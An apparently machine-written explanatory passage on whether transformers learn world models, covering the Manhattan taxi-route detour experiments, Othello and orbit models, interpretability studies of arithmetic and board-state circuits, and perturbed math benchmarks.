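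One bad turn in 30 continuations fails a pair on the compression test, so a model with a good map that makes occasional errors might score badly. But its score would fall quickly as the number of continuations rises. If a pair passes 10 independent continuations with probability 0.14, it should pass 30 with probability $0.14^3$, or about 0.003. The shortest-path model scored 0.14 with 10 continuations and 0.10 with 30. So most pairs that fail do so within the first 10 continuations, and a small group keeps passing as the test gets longer. This looks much more like a model that handles some places properly and others not at all.

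The metrics are partly unfair to the shortest-path models. Distinction recall counts a legal but wasteful turn as one that the model should accept, but a model that imitates shortest routes well will give such turns almost no probability. Compression is a fairer measure for the plain shortest-path model, because the shortest way from a corner to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the corner. In the noisy trips, however, earlier turns carry information about where the traffic is, so even a perfect predictor might continue differently from the same corner after different histories. These problems apply much less, if at all, to the random-walk model.

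The result also depends on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model scores 0.99 on compression, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11 because it accepts nearly every continuation. With a threshold of 10%, its distinction recall is 1.00 and its compression score is 0.16. Vafa and colleagues found no threshold at which any of their models did well on all the measures.

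### Drawing the map

The researchers also tried to draw the city that each model's routes would require. They kept every intersection in its true position and went through 6,400 of the model's routes one at a time. They drew the real streets where a route was legal and added a false street where it took a turn that does not exist, choosing the street that made as many of the following turns as possible legal. They limited the length of each street and the number of streets at each intersection, and allowed at most one street in each compass direction.

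Some streets on the maps are labelled north-west where they leave an intersection but run east, and others would have to pass over several streets. For the random-walk model, when the procedure was limited to four streets per intersection and half a mile per street, it still could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

The random-walk model's errors don't behave like the occasional random mistakes of a model with a correct map. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and corrupted them at the same rate at which the random-walk model made errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the tangled map drawn from the model's own routes. Both maps are only summaries of routes, drawn under rules that the researchers chose, and should not be taken as pictures of something stored in the network.

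### Forced turns

A detour in these experiments is a forced legal turn that replaces the one the model chose. At each step of a test trip, the researchers made a detour with a fixed probability, and the model had to continue from its new position. Random detours used a randomly chosen legal turn, and adversarial detours used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. A detour always left a route to the destination within the models' limit of 100 directions.

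In the final version of the paper, random detours at 1% of steps cut the share of valid routes from 0.99 to 0.69 for the shortest-path model and from 0.96 to 0.52 for the noisy-path model. The random-walk model stayed at 0.99. Even when detours replaced 75% of its turns, 0.74 of its routes were valid. The earlier version has somewhat different results for random detours:

| Training trips | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
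|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adversarial detours were only slightly worse for the shortest-path model (0.63 at 1%), and they lowered the random-walk model's result to 0.66 at 75%. The noisy-path model's result at 1% changed from 0.74 to 0.52 between versions. With standard errors of about 0.05, this change is too large to attribute to chance, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from whether the noisy-path model does better or worse than the shortest-path model. The random-walk model has a large advantage in both versions.

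The survival formula $(1-q)^L$ makes it possible to estimate how many diverted trips the models rescued. Shortest-path trips average 41 tokens, and three of these are the origin, the destination and the end marker, which leaves 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the probability of a trip without any detour is

$$0.99^{38} \approx 0.68.$$

The measured shares were 0.67 and 0.69. By this estimate, the shortest-path model completed the undisrupted trips and failed on nearly all the others, so its recovery rate $r$ was close to zero.

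The estimate is rough because trips vary in length, and short ones are more likely to avoid a detour. This makes little difference at 1%, but it matters at 10%, where the formula gives 0.02 for a trip of 38 turns and the measured value is 0.09. If half the trips had 10 turns and the other half had 66, the average would still be 38, but 17% of trips would meet no detour. The measured 0.09 is therefore not evidence of recovery from detours.

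A random replacement may also match the model's own turn, leaving the route unchanged. This could be common, since half of all intersections have at most two legal exits. But if it happened half the time, about 83% of trips would be undisturbed at a detour rate of 1%, and the shortest-path model should have completed at least that many. It completed far fewer, so either most replacements changed the route or the test trips were much longer than average.

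The random-walk model's training trips average about 49 turns, so a 75% detour rate means around 37 forced turns on a trip of that length. To complete three quarters of such trips, the model must fail after fewer than 1% of the forced turns.

The random-walk model probably handles forced turns better because random walks contain every sort of turn, including pointless ones, so a forced turn looks like ordinary training text. Shortest-path trips never contain a wrong turn. After a wrong turn, the directions so far are no longer the beginning of any shortest path, and the model has to continue a kind of text it has never seen, even if the intersection appeared in many other training trips. Imitation learners have the same problem with unfamiliar states. Dijkstra's algorithm produced every shortest-path training trip, but its guarantee does not extend to the model trained on them. The amount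 of training data doesn't seem to explain the random-walk model's advantage. The noisy-path model was the same size and processed more text in total, going through its 1.7 billion training tokens five times, while the random-walk model went through 4.7 billion tokens once.

### What the 67% figure means

The experimenters gave each chosen turn a 1% chance of being replaced, and accuracy fell to 67% in the shortest-path result reported in the earlier version of the paper. Most people who have heard of the experiment have heard that the drop came from closing 1% of Manhattan's streets. That mistake appears in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article that quotes Vafa. Closing 1% of the streets would have meant deleting about 98 of them, and the experimenters deleted none.

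The article also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, which leaves out the one that stayed at 0.99.

Closing a street makes even a perfect map of the old Manhattan wrong, just as a closure did to the printed directions in the four-junction town. A detour leaves every street open, so a model with that map would still pass the detour test at any rate of detours. The detour test is therefore milder, and the shortest-path model failed it even though the environment had not changed and only the trip so far was unusual.

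When each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of average-length trips include at least one. The result suggests that the model failed on most of those trips.

### Othello and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues also applied the same measures to two existing transformers trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. One was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games made of legal moves.

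The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, meaning it failed to treat two openings alike even when they led to the same board. With 1% random detours, the share of games it completed legally fell from 1.00 to 0.66, and with 10% it fell to 0.05. A game has up to 60 moves, so at the 1% rate the survival formula gives 0.55 for a player that never recovers from a detour. The championship model did a little better, possibly because a detour near the end of a game leaves few moves in which to go wrong.

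The synthetic-game model scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and detours hardly affected it, however frequent they were. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a model that passes these tests almost perfectly, at least for a board game with fixed rules, so the failures in Manhattan do not come from the training objective alone. In both settings, training on the more varied and less purposeful examples produced the better model.

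The researchers also tested general-purpose language models on seating puzzles, in which three people fill three seats and statements such as "A is two seats away from C" narrow down the arrangements. GPT-4 answered every puzzle correctly when the statements left only one possible arrangement. In the compression test, GPT-4 received two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible. The test measured whether it accepted the same further statements after each set. GPT-4 scored 0.21, and the other models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored from 0.08 to 0.53.

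These scores are less informative than the Manhattan ones. The test compared five further statements for each puzzle and counted any disagreement as a failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would also score 0.21. GPT-4 may have had an inconsistent picture of the puzzle, or a sound one and made a mistake in one judgement out of six. Unlike the test with 10 and 30 continuations, this one can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

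### Changing the training

The way a model is trained on the trips may matter as well as the choice of trips. Teoh and colleagues trained on the random-walk trips and found that performance had not settled after one pass through the data, the number used in the original study, so they made six. With ordinary next-token training, 85% of routes were then valid under 75% random detours, compared with 74% in the original study.

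They also tried their own method, next-latent prediction. At each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. During training, a small extra network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token, and its errors help adjust both networks. These predictions can be accurate only if the current hidden state already contains whatever matters about the trip so far, so training pushes the transformer to keep a compact record of its position. The finished model gives directions without the extra network.

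Teoh and colleagues compared this with two methods that train a model to predict several future tokens at once, standard multi-token prediction and a variant called JTP:

| Training method | Valid, no detours | Valid, 75% detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 |
| JTP | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 |
| Next latent | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 |

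Next-latent prediction scored best on compression and tied for first on detours. It left 5% of routes failing, compared with 15% after longer training.

However, the table doesn't fit well with the idea that compression measures what a model needs to handle detours. Vafa and colleagues saw the similar ranking of their three models on the two tests as a sign that the measures were good. Here, multi-token prediction removes as many detour failures as next-latent prediction does, but its compression score is no better than the baseline's. JTP has half the baseline's compression score and handles detours slightly better. A model can apparently get back on course without treating all routes to a corner alike, as long as the differences don't lead to an illegal turn. A low compression score is a reason to test a model with detours, but it can't replace the test.

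Better training methods have done much less for models trained on shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), every detour was a legal turn other than the model's first choice, so no replacement could leave that choice unchanged. With 1% detours and 1,000 trials, the next-token baseline completed 69.2% of routes, almost exactly the original figure. Predicting eight tokens at once raised this to 71.6%, and the paper's best method reached 73.3%. If every trip had 38 turns, the baseline would have recovered from about one detour in twenty and the best method from about one in five. The random-walk models recovered from nearly all their detours.

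Zhong and colleagues also describe how multi-token training can do harm. Suppose the training data contain two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model that predicts two steps ahead learns that E comes after C and after D. The part of the training signal that rewards reaching E from A then strengthens every step that could lead there, including the step from A to D, which no training path contains and which may not exist. In a five-state toy model, this false link became stronger. In a larger model of an artificial street network, training on four tokens at once raised the probability of such illegal shortcuts about sixfold, from 0.002% to 0.013%. The risk is tiny for one turn, but it recurs at every turn of a long trip.

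To fix this, they compare the model's prediction of a future hidden state with the hidden state it computes after processing the real steps in between, so training also penalises predictions that skip those steps. This reduced the rate of illegal shortcuts to 0.008%, which is still above the next-token baseline.

In all three Manhattan studies, the detour test changes the turns but not the map. An experiment on closures would have to delete streets, score the routes on the reduced map, and compare them with a fresh run of Dijkstra's algorithm. It would also have to test the model both with and without a list of the closures, because a failure without the list might only mean that the model lacked the information. These models would need new training before they could use a list, because their text consists of origins, destinations and directions, and can't express that a street is closed.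 The choice of streets to delete would also matter, as it did in the city with one bridge.

### From orbits to forces

The question given to a system can also change while its environment stays the same. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect), even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

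The simulation moved the planets by Newton's laws. If the transformer had acquired those laws, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's formula for this is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, and the predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that matched its answers. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One of them made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions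 and velocities as its input, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The question itself may explain part of this failure. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Positions alone therefore give a model little information about the strength of the force. A program that searches for formulas will also return one even when the answers follow no law, so five strange formulas need not mean that the network contains five strange laws. But the force always points at the sun, so its direction can be worked out from the positions, and the model still predicted direction poorly in our own solar system. The safest conclusion is that the model predicted orbits very well without learning physics that it could apply to forces.

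An experiment with Othello in the same paper suggests that such models learn the distinctions their training rewards and blur others. Vafa and colleagues took models that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reproduce the whole board. The boards often had disks of the wrong colour, yet the legal next moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. In further tests, the models tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same moves. The blurred distinctions don't matter for choosing the next legal move, but they do matter when a task depends on the rest of the board.

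## Evidence from inside trained networks

A model that fails after a forced turn may have no usable map of the streets, or it may have a good map but lose track of its position on it. Route scores can't distinguish these explanations, because both faults produce the same wrong turns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, examine the numbers inside the network instead. They have found rules of thumb in some networks and a compact general procedure in another. A recent study found that the random-walk Manhattan model has a nearly correct map but does not always use it correctly.

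### Probing, patching and ablation

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. Between the attention layers, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain thousands of neurons, process each position separately. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state in proportion to that number. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every possible next token. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means the token is more probable.

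A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations, such as which intersection a taxi has reached. If a probe works on new examples, the fact can be recovered from the activations. That doesn't prove that the network uses the fact, and a powerful probe may have computed it from other information in the activations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, of a network that stores only the list of moves in a board game. A strong enough probe could learn to turn that list into the current board. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, is too weak to do this, so its success is better evidence that the network itself stores the current board.

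Patching tests whether a network uses the information in one of its components. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the component's activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the output moves towards the answer for the second input. If it does, the component affects the answer, though the experiment doesn't show what the component computes.

Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. If accuracy drops, the network needed the component for that task. If accuracy doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may do the same job. Researchers can also ablate everything except a chosen set of components. If the network still answers correctly, that set is sufficient for the task. All these edits can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, so careful researchers compare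 them with random edits of the same size.

### Arithmetic with many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used all three methods to study how Llama3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, does arithmetic. Their running example is "226 − 68 =". The model represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so the problem has four tokens and the model must produce 158 in a single step, without writing out any working.

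They began by patching in activations from unrelated problems such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the right answer (158) and $r'$ is the answer to the other problem (38), the effect of a patch is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right],$$

where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it. The effect is large if the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

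Only a few attention heads had much effect. Three of them each copied one token (226, the minus sign or 68) to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network raised the score of the right answer. Consistent with this, a linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

The researchers then ablated everything outside this set of components. The remaining components kept 96% of the full network's performance, measured by the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. The sets differed between addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

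Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or when its digits fit a template such as "6 in the tens place". Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation into types like these.

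A few such patterns can identify an answer. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The network adds up scores instead of eliminating candidates. Each neuron that responds to the problem adds a little to the scores of certain numbers, and the network outputs 158 if that number has the highest total.

The 91% figure depends on a fairly generous matching rule. If a pattern covered 10,000 problems, for example, the researchers took the 10,000 problems on which a neuron was most active and counted a match if at least 60% of them fitted the pattern. This threshold is demanding for a narrow pattern, but half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already score about 50% on that pattern.

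Ablation gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons of one type, average accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% to 66%, and it fell less on problems that didn't fit. The loss was partial because several other types still supported the right answer, and because some neurons had never responded to all the problems they should have covered.

The researchers expected that the model might fail when too few rules applied to a problem. They compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong and found slightly more matching neurons, on average, for the wrong ones. But on the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons together added a little less to the right answer's score. This difference was small, and it is partly the same error described another way, because the model gives a wrong answer whenever another number scores higher than the right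 one.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a robust algorithm. But a collection of simple patterns can also be an algorithm. For example, by the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 uniquely determine any whole number from 0 to 1,000. Neurons that computed those remainders without error could therefore support an exact method. The neurons in Llama3-8B are heuristic because they miss cases they should cover, and nobody has proved that other neurons always compensate for those misses.

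The researchers point out two other limits of the study. People chose the list of patterns, so a neuron that follows a less familiar rule would count as unexplained. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time might also work quite differently, since the methods taught in schools depend on separating the digits.

The researchers report similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, but the last two were bad at arithmetic. With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 96% of subtractions right, compared with 4% for Pythia and 9% for GPT-J. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study doesn't cover models that write out their working or run a calculator.

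### Addition on a clock

A small network can learn a much tidier method. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The transformer had learned to add using trigonometric identities and Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into regular waves.

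The idea is to turn each number into an angle. On a clock with $n$ hours, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi a/n$, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones, and a similar identity gives its sine. A candidate answer $c$ can then receive the score

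$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right),$$

which is exactly 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The whole number $k$ sets how fast the hand turns. For 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock with $k=1$, the right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could let one of them win. Adding the scores from a second hand with $k=5$ gives 2 for the right answer and no more than 1 for any other.

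A short proof shows that this formula works for every pair of numbers on the clock, including pairs that never appeared in training, so it is a guaranteed algorithm. The proof applies to a trained network only if the network's numerical errors are always smaller than the gap between the top two scores, which has to be checked for each network.

It is not clear how far this result carries over to large language models. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that these models also add by a clock method, with numbers arranged along a helix. Experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* found separate circuits for separate digit positions, and interventions on those circuits confirmed that they affect the answer. In 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* listed some studies that found loose heuristics and others that found structured pathways for each digit,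 and described the question as open.

The two sides may partly be describing the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to results with a 6 in the tens place as one rule among many, but it could equally be part of a circuit that computes the tens digit. To settle this, researchers would need to know whether such neurons together cover every case.

### The Othello board

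The same dispute has gone on for longer over OthelloGPT, which did very well on the two-route and detour tests. It is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside a network that predicts Othello moves. Linear probes did badly, while more powerful probes were about 98% accurate. Mitchell was not impressed, because the powerful probes might have worked out the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. She changed her mind after Neel Nanda and others trained linear probes that were 99.5% accurate at labelling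 each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. When the researchers edited the numbers that encoded the board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, so the network was using this information.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) then studied how the network works out the state of the board. They found many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct the result.

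They also found neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and single neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron matters much. They described their post as an interim report and said they could not rule out that the network also contains a single succinct algorithm.

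These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The probes and edits show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) accepts that two-step account even though it looks for the rules encoded by individual neurons. Researchers still disagree about whether many local rules count as a model of the game. Mitchell thinks they fall short of the abstract model a person might have, because they are specific to one board and would not easily transfer to, say, a 10×10 board.

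Commenters under the post replied that any fast parallel algorithm would look like this. A standard circuit for adding numbers consists of simple logical operations, and nobody would recognise it as addition by looking at a few of them. The obvious way to find the current board is to go through the moves in order, which can take 60 steps. But the network has only eight layers, so doing many local checks at once may be close to the best it can do.

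This is a good objection to inferring that the whole model is a heuristic because its parts look like heuristics. But the model's errors are also evidence that it is one, since a correct program for Othello makes none. Lin and colleagues cite a figure of 0.01% for how often the model's top choice is illegal. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the same model gives to all illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The two figures measure different things, but the second shows a weakness late in the game that an average over all moves would mostly hide.

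### A good map that the model misreads

The Manhattan models became a popular example of the bag-of-heuristics view. Quanta Magazine's 2025 article *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes the navigation model as a corner-by-corner patchwork of conflicting guesses that failed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets. The researchers had actually forced turns rather than blocked streets. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the released models and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. Their paper is a September 2026 preprint that other groups have not yet had time to check.

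The researchers first looked for the network's record of the taxi's position. For each intersection, they averaged the network's 1,600 internal numbers over many visits and subtracted the overall average. The resulting direction serves as a signature for that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new trip, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current state. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

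To test whether the model uses these signatures, the researchers set up pairs of intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but by different moves. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the signature of X and added that of T. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that was right for T. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's signature.

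They also tested whether the model represents where each street leads. They trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the next intersection's signature from the current state, and tested the probes at intersections left out of their training. The probes picked the right intersection out of 4,516 in 89.2% of tests, compared with 0.03% for a control with shuffled answers. The tests covered about 2,400 streets, a quarter of the total, and counted some of them many times, so the result should not be shortened to "89.2% of streets", as it sometimes is.

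Controls like this matter because even an untrained network contains some usable information. A linear probe recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the trained model ($R^2 = 0.988$), but it also scored about 0.5 on a network of the same design with random parameters.

The model tracks its position by updating it. When the researchers erased the position information from all earlier steps of trips about 30 moves long, the accuracy of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Restoring that information for the last six steps raised the accuracy to 91.7%.

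The model chooses its route using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the network that encode the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but on trips of 18 to 32 moves the share that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. So even with a good map, the model doesn't seem to search the way Dijkstra's algorithm does. Heading towards the destination along legal streets is a heuristic that suits Manhattan's grid, but in a city with one bridge it could lead a driver to a part of the riverbank far from the bridge.

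The model makes illegal moves because the signatures overlap. The 4,516 signatures mostly lie within 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. Storing more items than there are independent directions in this way is called superposition. On average, the angle between a signature and its nearest neighbour is 48°. If the signal for the true intersection has strength $w$, a neighbour at angle $\theta$ therefore receives a signal of strength $w\cos\theta$ by accident, and the true intersection leads by only

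$$w(1-\cos\theta).$$

At 48°, the lead is about a third of $w$. Random variation in the other signals can reverse it, and does so more easily when $w$ is small.

Most of these errors are harmless. Intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar signatures, so when the model confuses two of them, the move it picks is usually legal at both. The model can then use the record of recent positions to recover the correct location.

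The position signal is weakest when the model has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These states make up 0.1% of all states on ordinary training trips. On trips between random pairs of intersections from the original study's map-drawing test, they make up 5.4% of states but account for 57% of the trips that ended in an illegal move.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 1,681 illegal moves. In about a quarter of them, the strongest signal was for a wrong intersection with different exits. In another quarter, the signal for the right intersection was still the strongest, but the signals for wrong intersections were together enough to promote an illegal move. In 29%, the position signal had broken down almost completely. Most of the rest occurred late in long trips, when a separate signal that promotes stopping had become active. In the main types of failure, strengthening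 the true signal or clearing the interference removed most of the probability of illegal moves, while random edits of the same size reduced it much less.

The detour failures in this model also seem to come from unfamiliar states, not from a shortcut that a single forced turn exposes. A single forced turn weakened the position signal no more than one of the model's own turns did, but repeated forced turns kept the taxi far from its destination for a long time, on routes quite unlike those in training.

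A low score on the two-route test is weak evidence that a model has no map. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes to the same corner, of which 94 failed the test, and in every pair the model's internal position was correct at the end of both routes. The failures came later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the corner correctly almost every time.

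As a final check, they added the correct intersection's signature after every move, in effect giving the model a reliable position signal. On trips between random pairs, the share without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. With adversarial detours at 75% of steps, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating only about a quarter of the failures. Either the model has other problems with detours, or the added signal does not fully correct the model's position tracking. In a separate run without the added signal, the model stopped at the wrong place on about one trip in nine.

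### The shortest-path model and a third possibility

The shortest-path model, whose accuracy fell to 67% with 1% detours, did much worse. Only 12.7% of its intersections passed the 90% test, and its street probes were right 23.5% of the time. The noisy-path model scored 17.1% and 12.2% on the same two measures. Both models have a working goal compass but, by these measures, a poor map. The model with the good map had hardly suffered from 1% detours, so the popular account of the 67% result may be roughly right about the shortest-path model.

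The low scores depend partly on how the researchers looked for positions. In another experiment on the shortest-path model, averaged signatures identified the right position 53.9% of the time, and a trained linear probe did so 92.3% of the time. However, editing the position along the probe's directions changed the model's next move as intended in only 20.5% of cases. The network evidently contains considerable information about the taxi's position, but the researchers could not find it in a form that reliably controls the next turn.

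The random-walk model suggests that a network can have correct knowledge but use it unreliably. This is a third possibility beyond the two people often ask about, which are that the network has learned an algorithm or a set of heuristics. A driver with a perfect map has the same problem if they are mistaken about which junction they are at. A guaranteed algorithm such as Dijkstra's would not help, because it would return a provably shortest route from the wrong starting point.

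This possibility affects how to improve a system. A network without the map needs training examples that teach it the streets. If the network already has the map, keeping the position signal strong may be enough, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long trips that are still far from their destination to the training data.

Teoh and colleagues trained two smaller random-walk models, which show how much reliability can vary between networks with similar maps. On trips between random pairs, the large model ranked the wrong intersection first at 1.52% of steps and corrected itself within five moves 67.8% of the time. The smaller model with ordinary next-token training made this error at 0.56% of steps and corrected itself 91.2% of the time. Multiplying each error rate by the share not corrected, $q(1-r)$, gives about 0.5% of steps for the large model and 0.05% for the small one. The small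 model's map was no better, and its street probes did slightly worse (81.9%). But it went through the training data six times and the large one only once, so size may not be the reason for the difference in reliability.

Beckmann and colleagues trained a copy of the same next-token model and checked it at intervals to see how these abilities develop. After 1,500 updates, it had the exact set of legal exits for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections passed the test for position, and it completed 4% of trips with detours. Detour success rose to 29% after 10,000 updates and 77% at the end of training, when nearly every intersection passed the position test. A model can therefore learn which turns are legal well before it can tell similar intersections apart.

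It is less clear why networks form maps when they could store a list of streets. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, made transformers memorise the individual links of large artificial networks of points. The models arranged the points so that their positions reflected distances across the whole network, including between points that had never appeared together, although a lookup table of links would have satisfied the training objective. With some training on complete paths, the models could find paths they had never seen in full, a task that would be very hard to learn from a lookup table. But retrieval from such an arrangement is approximate, whereas a table returns exactly the links it stores, and the authors warn that a model may produce links that do not exist.

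## Experiments that alter tasks for language models, robots and game players

Companies seldom let outsiders examine the networks inside the most capable AI models, but anyone who can use a model can change the task they give it. Researchers usually take a task that a system already solves, change one detail without making a correct method fail, and measure how far the score falls. The forced turns in Manhattan were such a change, because Dijkstra's algorithm can find a route from any corner.

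A lower score on the altered task doesn't prove that the system was using a shortcut. The altered task may be harder, so that even a system with a correct method would make more mistakes. Or the system may have a good method but misread the altered input, which is a perception failure.

Researchers need a baseline, such as a person or an algorithm known to be correct, to find out whether the altered task is harder. If the baseline does equally well on both versions, the system's score probably didn't fall because of extra difficulty. A score for random actions is also useful, because a system that has dropped to that level may have lost all its skill at the task.

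Researchers also need enough runs to rule out chance. If a system's true success rate is $p$, the rate measured over $n$ independent runs typically differs from it by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a system's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 3.5 points with 200. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 95% to 30%, even with few runs, but it could explain many published differences between rival systems.

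### Word problems and pulleys

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered questions from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Language models of the time did worse on the altered questions. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Adding more clauses lowered the average score and made the results more variable. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered every model's score.

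These changes test different things. New names leave the calculation unchanged. New numbers keep the same steps but can make the arithmetic harder. Extra clauses usually add steps, so even a model that uses the right method would do worse if it had a small chance of error at each step.

The best evidence of a shortcut comes from adding an irrelevant clause to a question. Suppose Ann buys 12 pencils on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, and 3 of Tuesday's pencils are red. She has 20 pencils, whatever their colour, but a model that has learned to use every number in a question might subtract 3. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests a similar explanation, that the models matched patterns from training questions that contained only necessary information. But irrelevant details can also distract people, so a human baseline would be useful.

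*MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered harder problems, from the MATH collection, in two ways. Simple perturbations leave the original method valid, while hard perturbations change the wording only a little but make that method fail, so the solver needs a more difficult one.

One can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them from the two ends. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 101, so the total is 5,050. The same method works for the numbers from 1 to 200, but not for the squares from $1^2$ to $100^2$, because the pairs no longer have equal totals. A solver who still multiplies one pair's total by 50 has applied a memorised method without checking its precondition.

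A lower score on hard perturbations is more difficult to interpret, because most people would also find the sum of squares harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the hard version of MATH-Perturb makes the problems somewhat more complex. The wrong answers are therefore more informative than the score. A model that gives the answer the old method would have produced is using a shortcut, while one that chooses a suitable new method but makes an algebra mistake has found the problem hard.

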